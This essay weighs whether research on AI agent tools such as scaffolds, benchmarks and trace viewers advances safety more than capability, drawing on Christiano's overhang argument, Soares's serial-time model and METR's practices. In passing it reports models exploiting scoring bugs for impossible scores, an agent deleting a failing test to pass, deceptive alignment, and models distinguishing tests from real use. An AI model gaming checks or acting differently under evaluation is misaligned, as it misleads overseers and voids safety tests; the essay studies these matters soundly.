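# How to judge whether research on AI agent tools advances safety more than capability

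## What agent tooling is, and what it means for it to favour safety

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop that reads files, writes code, runs commands and acts on the results. The model itself only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called a scaffold or harness, lets it act on a computer. "Agent tooling" covers what people build around such agents: scaffolds, benchmarks that score agents, observability tools that show what an agent did, and systems that use agents to automate research.

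Much of this tooling makes agents both more capable and easier to watch. Capability here means the range and difficulty of the tasks that an AI system can do. Safety means progress towards AI systems that do not cause serious harm, including harm from acting against the intentions of the people in charge of them. Researchers who build agent tools, and their funders, often say that the work advances safety more than capability. Whether that is true depends partly on the tool and partly on what "more" means, which differs among the people who make the claim.

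### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a user tells an agent about a bug where the login page rejects any password that contains a space. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt, which is the text sent to the model. It contains general instructions, a list of tools the model may call (one of them runs commands on the user's machine), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the bug report. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "print the contents of the login file". The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

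The same steps then repeat. The model outputs a call to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns one failure. The model outputs a call to change the faulty line, the harness makes the change, and the tests pass on the second run. The model then produces a message with no tool call ("I fixed the password check"), and the loop ends. Real runs are more complicated. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives an example in which a one-line request to fix a login module might take the agent through several files, three rounds of tests and a correction of coding style. According to Bolin, a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

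The trace of such a run is the full record of its messages, visible reasoning, commands and outputs. Anyone who reads the trace of the login repair can check which line changed and whether the tests ran. The reasoning is recorded in less detail, because Codex receives it as a short plain-language summary and a block of encrypted text that OpenAI's servers can read but the user cannot. When the conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so anyone who wants the complete history must save the earlier items separately.

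### Four kinds of tooling

The scaffold made the model more capable by turning its text into a working login page. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, estimates that even a simple scaffold can cut error rates by half or more on many types of task. It also gives two reasons why scaffolds matter for safety. First, reasoning that passes through a scaffold is written as text or code, which people can inspect far more easily than the arrays of numbers inside a model. Second, users will build scaffolds around any model they can get, so a safety test of the model alone understates what it will do when they use it. Scaffolds can also limit what a model is permitted to do. Codex, for example, can confine the commands it runs to certain folders, although Bolin notes that this protection does not cover external tools that users add.

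A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. The login bug could be one such task. A tester would restore the fault, give the agent the bug report, and count a success if the tests pass. Knowing how many such faults its agent can repair helps a laboratory judge what precautions the agent needs. But grading a skill also speeds up progress in it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, attributes this mainly to rapid automated learning, as when the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and partly to developers adopting benchmarks as targets. The paper sees this as an opportunity and recommends benchmarks for tasks that society needs done well, such as negotiation. However, the effect does not depend on the benchmark's purpose, so a test of unaided bug-fixing gives developers the same target whether its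 designer wanted to warn the public or to sell agents.

Observability tools store traces, display them, search them and raise alarms. If an agent makes the tests pass by deleting the one that failed, a reviewer can find the deletion in the trace, but would probably miss it if they saw only the final message. An engineer can use the same trace viewer to learn why an agent spent forty steps in the wrong folder, and then rewrite its instructions so that the next run goes faster. Bolin describes an early version of Codex that listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which stopped the system from reusing earlier computation and made runs more expensive. An engineer could find that fault in a log of successive requests, and fixing it would make the agent cheaper to run without improving safety.

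Research-automation systems let agents do more of the research cycle, from proposing an experiment to writing the code, running it and reading the results. Forethought considers automating safety research one of the most promising uses of AI, arguing that safety techniques might keep up with more complex systems if safety research is automated early enough relative to capability research. But automating either kind of research relies on mostly the same tools. A system that can run a hundred experiments on detecting deception in models can also run a hundred on making training cheaper, and whoever controls the computing budget chooses between them.

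### Differential technological development

The claim that a tool favours safety applies an older principle, "differential technological development". Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats to human survival, for a policy of slowing down the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of beneficial ones, above all those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive, and vaccines and sensors, for example, should come before biological weapons.

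Bostrom also considered developments that help attackers and defenders equally, and called them neutral for security unless a responsible country makes them and gains an advantage over its potential enemies. Much agent tooling may belong in this middle category, so it matters what "equally" means.

Muehlhauser and Salamon, whom the research group Convergence Analysis quotes, later widened the principle to cover intellectual progress in general, including work in philosophy and decision theory. They want progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. This broader version matters for agent tooling because much of what a benchmark or a collection of traces yields is knowledge rather than a device.

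Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the idea for governments, companies and philanthropic funders. The first version of *Differential technology development* called for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Sandbrink and colleagues sort the relevant technologies into four groups:

- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm, either insidiously or through their potential for catastrophe.
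- Safety technologies modify a risky technology so that it does less harm.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk and leave the risky technology as it is.
- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits at lower risk.

Sandbrink and colleagues attach two conditions to the principle: someone must be able to foresee or identify a technology's effects, and someone must be able to change its timing. They seem to have become slightly less confident in the principle as a guide. Their December 2023 revision describes it as one way to generate policy options, which then need broader scrutiny, and the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach.

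Agent tools fit the four groups badly. A scaffold that confines an agent to one folder is a safety technology, but it is also risk-increasing if it lets the agent do something dangerous that the bare model could not. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives a reason to expect this difficulty in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on the same principle. Sandberg argues that people can judge a protective technology well when its effects are direct, but badly when it is general-purpose, because its effects are then mixed and unpredictable. Sandberg's clear case is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which counters one foreseeable threat without helping anyone build a quantum computer. A trace viewer for coding agents, by contrast, helps people build better coding agents.

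The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen takes these doubts further in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), which lists technologies that informed people classify in opposite ways, each side often thinking its answer obvious. A nuclear force able to retaliate after an attack can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter attack. A missile shield protects the country that owns it but may also make that country readier to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep pace with AI, or might give companies and governments influence over individuals. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who withholds it from others. Bostrom's later work treats geoengineering as something to avoid in forms that individuals could deploy alone, while others see it as protection against climate change.

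Nielsen finds the same instability in the 2002 paper, which recommends surveillance and even superintelligence as ways to reduce risk. The paper lists superintelligence because it would help against dangerous nanotechnology, a prominent worry at the time. Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify it that way, and wonders how much such classifications depend on which risks have public attention. The principle still has some use. Nielsen thinks that fire-retardant building materials, safer aircraft and successful work on aligning AI plainly qualify, though he also argues that some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up superintelligence. The practical advice is to reassess each line of work regularly, with independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds. That seems right for agent tooling, because whether a tool favours safety can change with who uses it and what else they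 have.

### What "faster than capability" can mean

Suppose safety and capability each had a score, and over a year in which researchers release a new agent tool, safety rises from 10 to 15 and capability from 100 to 110. Measured by ratio, safety advanced much faster, because it grew by 50% and capability by only 10%. Measured by gap, safety fell further behind, because the distance between the scores widened from 90 to 95. With these starting points and a capability gain of 10, any safety gain between 1 and 10 passes the ratio test and fails the gap test, so two honest people could easily disagree about whether the same project favours safety.

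Which reading is the better guide depends on how the gains continue. If safety and capability keep growing by the same percentages each year, the gap between them widens for three years and then shrinks, and safety passes capability in the eighth. If they instead keep gaining the same amounts, five points for safety and ten for capability, the gap grows forever. A ratio is therefore reassuring only to someone who expects safety gains to compound for long enough to close the gap.

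The scores are also fictional. Nobody has a common unit for safety and capability, and the gap reading needs one. Multiplying the safety scores by ten would change nothing in the world, but safety would then go from 100 to 150 instead of from 10 to 15, and would move ahead of capability. The ratio reading doesn't depend on the unit, but it needs a meaningful zero. If the safety scale started 100 points lower, the original rise from 10 to 15 would become a rise from 110 to 115, which is under 5%, and capability would be improving faster.

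Muehlhauser and Salamon's version of the principle depends on whether adequate safety arrives before dangerous capability, which neither calculation shows. Suppose capability becomes dangerous at 200, safety becomes adequate at 50, and the yearly gains stay at ten and five points. Safety is adequate after eight years and the danger arrives after ten, so safety comes in time even though the gap widens every year. If capability instead becomes dangerous at 150, the danger arrives after five years, when safety is at 35, even though safety has grown faster in proportion every year. When the two dates are close, a small change in timing can matter a great deal, and Forethought argues on these grounds that even a slight speed-up to a protective application could be worth having if it reverses the order. Order is also different from pace, and *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness,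 or distance from now* distinguishes a technology that comes after some other technology, one that comes in many small steps, and one that comes at a later date. A tool could make progress in agents more gradual and still make powerful agents arrive sooner.

The comparisons so far set one year against the year before. A funder deciding whether to pay for a tool needs the counterfactual effect, the difference between the world with the project and the world without it. Suppose that without the tool safety would have reached 11 and capability 109, because companies were about to make most of the same improvements to their agents anyway. The tool then added four points of safety and one of capability, narrowing the gap from 98 to 95, even though the gap widened over the year. Suppose instead that companies were about to build the safety features themselves, for their own debugging, and that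 the capability gain was new. Without the tool the scores would have been 14 and 100. In that case the tool looks bad on both readings, because it added 7% to safety and 10% to capability and widened the gap from 86 to 95. The published results would be identical in the two cases. The same comparison applies to a capability externality, meaning progress in general AI ability that a safety project causes as a side effect.

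Over a long enough period, most tools may have almost no counterfactual effect. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that if research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. On that view, a project changes when and in what order technologies arrive, but seldom whether they do. Forethought guesses that deliberate effort might bring forward an obviously profitable application by only weeks or months, and a commercially neglected one by many months or even years. Although these are guesses, they are a reason to ask how much companies already wanted a given agent tool.

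People take three main positions on agent tooling. Some think well-understood agents reduce risk, so tools for building and studying them are worth some acceleration of AI. Others think work that advances both safety and capability usually does harm, because it shortens the time that the slowest parts of safety research need. A third group would choose tools by who benefits from them, and speed up the applications that help people manage the dangers of AI.

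## The case that better-understood agents reduce risk

Paul Christiano did much to shape the view that understanding agents is worth some acceleration. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend. In 2023 its ARC Evals team was testing whether language models, given tools and a goal, could do dangerous things on their own, and had to decide how much of this work to publish. Christiano argued for publishing more, including test tasks, methods for running them, results for particular agents and discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. He would even have included small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

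Christiano accepted that such information might draw more money into AI. But he thought it would reduce the danger much more than the extra money would increase it, because people outside the laboratories would learn more from it than developers would. He was also not very worried that it might improve agents in particular, because he regarded agents as an unusually safe way to build powerful AI and thought it risky to neglect them.

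### Agents built from readable steps

Christiano compared two ways developers can reach the same level of performance. They can use a large model that does most of the work internally, or a smaller model in a scaffold that splits the work into steps people understand. He thought the scaffolded system was safer.

Part of the reason is that nobody has to define success for such a system as a number. AutoGPT, an early scaffold that repeatedly prompted a model to pursue a goal, took individual steps that a person would probably approve of, because the model was predicting at each step what a person would do. Training a model to maximise a number invites reward hacking, in which the system gets a high score without doing the job. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, but that forecast now looks wrong. METR, formerly ARC Evals, reported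 in June 2025 that recent models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the models whether users would want this, they answered that users would not. Christiano's argument doesn't cover all agents, however. When readers objected, he revised the post to stress that he was defending better scaffolding, not training agents end to end on long tasks.

Christiano also expected smaller models to be less deceptive. A model might behave well in training only because doing so serves its other aims, a problem known as deceptive alignment. He tied this risk to the complexity of the model that developers optimise as a whole. That model can be simpler if the scaffold supplies part of the ability. People can also inspect the agent's work and intervene between steps. In the login repair, for example, a reviewer could stop the agent after it has read the file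 and before it changes anything.

In the longer term, Christiano hoped to use such agents to train their successors. A model that reasons in writing and divides a problem into parts reaches better judgements than the same model answering immediately. Developers could train the model to match those judgements and then repeat the process, and people could follow the reasoning in each round. He had been describing versions of this plan since 2015. It depends on agents continuing to work through steps that people can read, and some researchers already doubted in 2023 that they would.

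He tentatively guessed that improvements in agent design do slightly more good than harm, but said he would hesitate to speed them up deliberately. He called doing so a very inefficient way to improve safety and strongly discouraged anyone from trying, because capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements. His argument therefore supports publishing what existing agents can do, including some detail on how they work. It gives much less support to building a better scaffold and presenting the scaffold itself as the contribution to safety.

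### The overhang argument

Christiano's concern about neglecting agents was mainly about timing. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a great deal for what AI could do, then a small later investment could produce a large jump in ability. Christiano compared this unused potential, called an overhang, to dry tinder, because companies would rush to pick up the easy gains once the incentives grew. Picking up some of those gains early leaves fewer for later, so slower progress afterwards partly offsets a speed-up today.

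Christiano saw the same pattern in hardware. If laboratories buy all the available AI chips today, they can train bigger models next year, but the next increase has to wait until the manufacturer TSMC makes more chips, and the one after that until somebody builds new factories. He even thought the world would be safer if a larger research community had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million and on worse computers, because further progress would have been more expensive and easier to regulate.

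His guesses about agents fit a simple formula, although he did not write one down. Suppose agent research moves AI ahead by one day now, and a fraction c of that day comes back later as slower progress. People lose one day in which AI is still weak and gain c days in which it is stronger. If each of those later days is worth v present days, the net effect, measured in present days, is

c × v − 1.

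Christiano guessed that the fraction c, the clawback, was 0.5, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He guessed that v was 2, "and in many cases much more", because once AI is powerful, many more researchers will be working on the problem, and they will be able to study real failures on systems closer to the ones that matter. Governments also respond mostly to what AI can already do. He thought an extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier.

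If c is 0.5 and v is 2, the later gain cancels the present loss. If c rises to 0.9 and v stays at 2, the net gain is 0.8 days. If c is 0, the whole day is lost, however valuable later days are.

| Clawback | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| c = 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| c = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| c = 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

These inputs are all one person's guesses, and the result can be positive or negative well within the range Christiano considered reasonable. He therefore called himself ambivalent about speeding up agents when considering timing alone. The formula also omits any safety benefit from agents being readable, which he would have added to the result.

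As one reader of the post noticed, the formula also assumes that progress will slow before the danger arrives. If the next big jump in ability is the catastrophic one, people have given up a day and get nothing back. Another reader suggested that early work on agents would make developers better at building powerful ones later, which would lower c, perhaps below zero. Christiano had already considered this effect and thought both theoretical analysis and the previous ten years of AI pointed the other way, though he admitted the question was not straightforward. A further objection is that some safety research needs a fixed amount of calendar time, so a busier day later cannot make up for a day lost early.

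### Whether the easy gains run out

The overhang argument drew closer criticism in 2024, after Rohan Subramani and Max Heitmann announced Aether, a small group that would study the safety of language-model agents. Their list of possible projects included designing a more sophisticated scaffold modelled on human cognition, which they marked as more clearly relevant to capability than to safety. A commenter called this project risky and thought it would be acceptable only if the group was very good at keeping secrets or had a specific reason to expect such designs to be safer.

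Another commenter defended work on scaffolds in terms close to Christiano's, arguing that scaffolds are easier to inspect than models and that studying effective designs early gives safety researchers time to develop methods that work with them. The commenter also thought it would be better for any boost from scaffolds to come soon than all at once around the time AI begins to improve itself. The critic replied that scaffolding might bring "a whole series of boosts", which would make the idea of using up the overhang naive. People can combine many kinds of scaffold, the critic argued, and some that fail with a weak model will work with a stronger one. Asked for a more detailed case, the critic declined to give one in public because it would have to describe the best ways to build scaffolds. The defender agreed that there would be a series of boosts but expected diminishing returns to research,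 so what matters is how many easy gains remain.

In a simple model, the quality of scaffolds depends only on the total effort put into them. If the field spends $1 million a day, a funder who adds $1 million puts it one day ahead. Once the field spends $10 million a day, that same $1 million is worth only a tenth of a day. The lead has shrunk by nine tenths, so c is 0.9. If spending only doubles, c is 0.5, and if it stays level, c is 0. The early lead shrinks as the field's spending grows, even if the boosts from better scaffolds never run out.

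The critic's point about stronger models is a more serious objection. If a scaffold works only with a model that nobody has trained yet, today's research may not be able to capture that gain early, and the overhang will form again with each new model. Work done now could even help developers exploit the new model faster. The reasoning above also assumes that early research doesn't affect future spending. If an impressive early agent attracted investors, the spending would come sooner, and less of the lost day would be recovered.

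### What spending in 2026 implies

Christiano's worry applied when the world spent billions on models and only millions on agents. That contrast was already fading by the time of the Aether discussion, in which another commenter said that companies were investing hundreds of millions of dollars in agent research, and it has now disappeared. In *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, Rojas (2026) puts businesses' 2026 spending on AI coding products at $34 billion, with 70% going to two companies. That market barely existed two years earlier.

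The $34 billion is customer spending, and much of it goes to running the models. But even if the sellers put only 1% of it into improving their scaffolds, that would be $340 million a year. They also have a strong motive to find easy improvements before their competitors do. Few easy gains in ordinary coding agents are likely to remain undiscovered for long.

By Christiano's own reasoning, the large increase in investment in coding agents, which once received little, should lower c. He noted that c must average zero over all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by one day makes powerful AI arrive exactly one day sooner. c is above average in fields with little investment, because they have more room to grow later, and below average in fields with a lot.

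How far c has fallen depends on how much growth is still to come. Growth from millions to billions is roughly a thousandfold, and in the simple model it returns almost the entire day. Another thousandfold increase, from $34 billion, would bring the total to about the size of the whole US economy. A further doubling or even a tenfold rise is easier to imagine. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the third-quarter revenue of one of the leading sellers of coding agents, though the figure covers all of Anthropic's products. If spending on agent research kept growing at 45% a quarter, it would double in about six months and grow tenfold in a little over a year and a half. A clawback of 0.5 would then still be possible if the dangerous period were further away than that.

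Much of the coming growth is going into computing capacity, though. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Christiano put c for computing hardware well below zero. Some evidence also suggests that scaffold design has reached diminishing returns. METR's *Notes* include a February 2026 measurement of how models perform inside the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex. A commenter in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* summarises the result as no significant difference from METR's own scaffolds. If so, companies' spending on their products has produced little improvement on METR's tasks beyond what a small nonprofit could achieve with its own scaffolds. However, those tasks have clear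 goals and automatic grading, and a scaffold may matter more in messier work.

A clawback somewhat below Christiano's 0.5 therefore seems a fair guess for general coding agents, and 0.9 is hard to defend. At 0.2, a speed-up is a net benefit only if a later day is worth more than five present days. It is not obvious that v has risen enough to make up for the lower clawback. In April 2026 METR published early results in which agents completed coding tasks that take weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Present days may already belong to the valuable later period that Christiano had in mind, which would make losing them worse.

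The same spending also makes any single project matter less. If companies spend $340 million a year on scaffolds, one day of the field's work costs about $930,000. A $100,000 grant then buys less than three hours, assuming it is as productive as the companies' money. With c at 0.2 and v at 2, the net loss is about an hour and a half. So the timing argument no longer gives much reason to speed up coding agents, but a small project that does so by accident probably does little harm. The case for such a project therefore depends on what people learn from it.

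### Who learns from a test of capabilities

Christiano thought people could learn a great deal from studying agents. Developers who underestimate their systems will spend too little on precautions. For example, how well a laboratory should guard a model against theft depends on what a thief could do with it. Evidence of dangerous abilities is also likely to prompt governments to act, unless a disaster does so first. Even a careful developer can go wrong by assuming that a model cannot do something, such as tell a test from real use.

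A study in METR's *Notes* from November 2026 used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two types apart, often because something in the environment looks fake. A developer who did not know this could mistake good behaviour in a test for proof of good behaviour everywhere.

Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk by tens of percent. He also guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes. This second guess does not depend on agents being safer than other systems. He told one reader that someone might support publication because they like sharing capability information in general or because they like certain improvements in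 agents, and that either reason would be enough.

The ratio is high partly because he thought publishing tests would do little harm. Enthusiasts were already pushing AI forward hard enough to run short of chips, money and trained people, so a few more would add little. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what they can do, so a published test mostly informs everyone else. Recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency, which do not require detailed knowledge of a model's strengths and weaknesses.

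He also doubted that most inventions in this area depend on any one person. Within two months of GPT-3's release, users had independently discovered several times that the model did better when it reasoned in writing, and people at OpenAI had discussed the idea before they trained the model. Developers also came up with agent scaffolds independently several times.

These reasons suggest that the ratio is greater than one, but they don't show that it is as high as 5 or 10. The benefit is especially hard to measure. According to METR's *Updates*, its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on incidents involving AI agents to the US Senate in September 2026. Evaluators' knowledge does therefore reach legislators, but this doesn't show whether it changes what they do. On the harm, Christiano mostly considered the case in which people underestimate AI and invest more once a test corrects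 them. Tests can also correct people who expect too much, and such results give investors no reason to hurry. For example, in a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools.

### What ARC Evals withheld and what METR publishes

ARC Evals only partly followed Christiano's advice. Its first public report, at the end of July 2023, described tests of whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. ARC Evals removed the complete transcripts of runs that used its scaffold, along with its more detailed accounts of where those agents did well and badly. Other safety evaluators could ask to see the unpublished material, and the team planned to share some of it with laboratories and policymakers.

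The team's best guess was that a fuller report would have reduced risk and done little to advance dangerous capabilities. It cited Christiano's essay for the reasoning, though it was less confident than he was and some of its staff disagreed. It also guessed that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved. But some of those who had read a draft to look for such risks had significant concerns about publishing more. Since there was no consensus and little public debate, the team chose to be cautious for now.

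ARC Evals also had an example of the harm that its critics feared. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, told the team that he got the idea from a description of its earlier tests in the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's document on the model's abilities and risks. ARC Evals thought that someone would soon have built a similar agent anyway, because the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, had started before the tests became public. Still, a short description of a safety test, without transcripts or scaffold code, had led directly to one of the best-known agents of that year.

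Another worry was that laboratories would compete for the best score. A reader suggested that ARC Evals publish only the best performance on each task, without naming the model. A team member replied that the report had done something similar by giving the number of agents that completed each task, which made models harder to compare.

METR now publishes that comparison. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plots named models by time horizon, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's policy is to publish an estimate for any public model once it has one it is confident in. The raw data and analysis code are public, and METR names the scaffolds it may use, including Claude Code and Codex. It has also released the kind of material it held back in 2023: guidelines in March 2024 for getting the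 best performance out of an agent, then a software platform for running such tests, and in October 2025 a dataset of agent transcripts that show cheating and other behaviour that undermines evaluations.

METR keeps many of its tasks private, mostly so that developers cannot train on them, and the chart does not colour the models by company. When a critic complained that long software tasks were close to the last thing laboratories should be optimising, a METR researcher, speaking personally, gave a defence much like Christiano's. The researcher argued that the public learns more from the chart than companies do, because companies already believe that AI may soon improve itself and are working towards it, while the public does not believe this. If the chart were mainly speeding up AI, the researcher added, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, and business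 customers would be choosing products by time horizon. Neither seemed to be happening. That is an insider's impression, but the researcher did specify what would count as evidence of harm.

With the newest systems, companies' control over their own information now restricts METR more visibly than any fear of speeding up agent development. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. The confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February allows staff to use only public information when they comment on a laboratory. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. Until a company had approved the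 use of that information, it could also have left the project without METR telling anyone.

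## The case against work that advances safety and capability together

According to Christiano's timing argument, losing a day now can be worth it if enough busier days are gained later. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, rejected this kind of trade in 2022. He kept meeting researchers who said their work was good overall because it advanced alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) more than capability. Soares thought most such projects did more harm than good because they used up calendar time, which alignment researchers cannot replace by hiring.

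### The serial-time model

Soares explained this with a deliberately simple example in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. For 900 of them, the work splits into five-year pieces that different people can do at once, so 180 people could finish in five years. More realistically, he wrote, it might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years, which Soares calls serial time, consist of four parts that can run side by side but take 25 years each, however many people join.

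If powerful AI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. But if a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work and also brings powerful AI forward by two years, the AI arrives after 24 years, a year before the serial parts are ready. The project has then caused the failure despite doing 90% of the alignment work. This is why Soares was not persuaded by researchers who offered two units of alignment progress for one unit of capability.

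The serial work he had in mind was mostly conceptual, such as finding the right theory of how minds pursue goals. He compared it to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, both of which he thought required someone to withdraw for years and rethink the subject. He also thought that fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts until a younger generation trained in them finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, 25 years is an optimistic estimate of the time required.

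Observing how current systems behave is much more parallel, because many people can do it at the same time. Most agent tooling supports this kind of work. Benchmarks and trace viewers let more people study more agents. In Soares's model, this adds labour where a lack of labour isn't what limits progress.

Soares also imagined a conscientious capability researcher who answers that alignment will go faster once there is a dangerous system to study and the best scientists are working on the problem. Christiano valued later days for much the same reason. Soares replied that this would add researcher-years but not calendar years. He expected only a few years to remain by then, because several groups would make the same discoveries, publish most of them and guard the rest badly.

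He made an exception for theoretical research on agents, even where it might advance capability, because more of its steps had to happen in sequence and he expected the people doing it to be more careful about publishing. He admitted that unusual research, if it speeds up AI at all, might do so by a lot.

### How often lost time is decisive

In the example, losing two years makes the researchers fail because they have exactly one year to spare. If powerful AI were 40 years away, they would finish with or without the speed-up, and if it were ten years away, they would fail either way. In general, if the serial work needs S years and powerful AI is T years away, a speed-up of d years turns success into failure only when T is at least S but less than S + d.

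Someone who is unsure of T can still estimate the probability that a speed-up causes failure. If T is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50 years, a two-year speed-up causes failure with a probability of 2 in 40, or 5%, and a one-day speed-up with a probability of about 1 in 14,600. Even the smaller probability matters when the loss is permanent, and the risks from many small projects add up. But a project that causes a one-day speed-up and raises the chance of success by one in a thousand would still be well worth doing.

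The model is therefore a much stronger argument against large accelerations than against small ones. Soares seems to have had large accelerations in mind, since he singled out people who did capability work at the leading laboratories and justified it by its benefits for alignment. The argument is weaker against a small trace viewer, unless the viewer's safety benefit is close to zero.

One reader asked whether capability research has serial and parallel parts too. If it does, a project brings powerful AI closer only by advancing the part that everyone else is waiting for. A scaffold that companies could have built at any time by assigning a few more engineers would not make powerful AI arrive sooner. The reader suspected that Soares would say powerful AI needs little further serial research. Even so, chip factories and data centres take time to build, and better scaffolds don't directly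 speed up their construction.

### Engineering, and methods that need to last only a while

Another reader noticed that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which may be the most serial kinds of work. Engineering can go much faster when more people join, as it does in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that engineers can divide up a problem only after somebody has specified it, and that nobody yet knew, even in principle, how to align a powerful AI. Once researchers had a framework, many engineers could help.

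Soares later added that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time, because each talented newcomer tends to start a new direction. This may show that the problem is hard to divide, but it could also happen because a young field is sensibly trying many ideas at once.

The engineering reply seems right for some agent work. Engineers know what it means to keep an agent inside one folder or to catch it deleting a test, and adding more engineers can lead to better safeguards. The reply is less convincing for the problem that worried Soares most, which is how to give the right goals to a system much more intelligent than people.

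But perhaps nobody has to solve that problem before the first dangerous systems arrive. A third reader imagined a "craft" of alignment that works for systems of roughly human ability without a complete theory. People could use those systems to improve the craft for the next generation, and repeat this as long as the safety methods stayed ahead. The 25-year requirement would then shrink to the time needed for each step. This depends on AI improving gradually, and probably on developers agreeing not to build systems beyond what they can align. Observability tools would be more valuable here than in Soares's model, because people would have to check at every step whether the craft still worked.

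### Whether AI can shorten the slow part

Soares's figure of 25 years is based on people doing the thinking. In his example, the two-year speed-up leaves researchers 24 years to do 25 years' work, but they would still finish if AI doubled their pace in the final year. They would need much more help if powerful AI were five years away, because the serial work would have to run at an average of five times the human pace. If a project then took away one of those years, the required pace would rise to 6.25 times the human pace.

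Mathematics is a good place to look for such help, because Soares used it as an example of slow work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. It is no longer plausible that theoretical work must always move at the speed of human thought, at least once someone has stated the problem precisely.

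Much of alignment has not reached that stage. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution of alignment research, while the bottleneck is choosing a direction and turning vague worries into precise questions (formalisation). AI can suggest such questions, but Africa thinks people must still judge whether they capture the original worry. In March 2026, Africa did not expect this to change within 18 months.

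This view may underrate the evidence from mathematics, because proving a hard theorem often requires new concepts. But a mathematician can tell that a new concept works when it yields a valid proof, while researchers have no comparable way to check whether a definition of deception covers the cases that matter.

Early attempts at automation have also favoured work that is easy to check. Anthropic calls fixing known alignment failures a natural testbed for automated researchers, partly because public benchmarks can measure success. It contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where people may miss an automated researcher's errors. AI may therefore speed up the parallel part of alignment research well before the serial part.

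Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives a reason for more optimism in the discussion of his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He agrees that companies will want AI to be good at conceptual thinking because ordinary science requires it. He also thinks much alignment research resembles biology or computer science, where people judge results reasonably well. But he warns in the essay that AI able to do science broadly may arrive only after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly and much of the time for alignment research has passed.

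The help also comes from capability research. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in AI for mathematics partly because people see combining mathematical precision with machine learning as the key to general intelligence. An AI that shortens the serial work of alignment would probably also shorten any serial work left in capability. The evidence from 2026 therefore gives good reason to doubt the fixed 25 years, but less reason to expect safety to be ready first.

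### The minimal-externality rule

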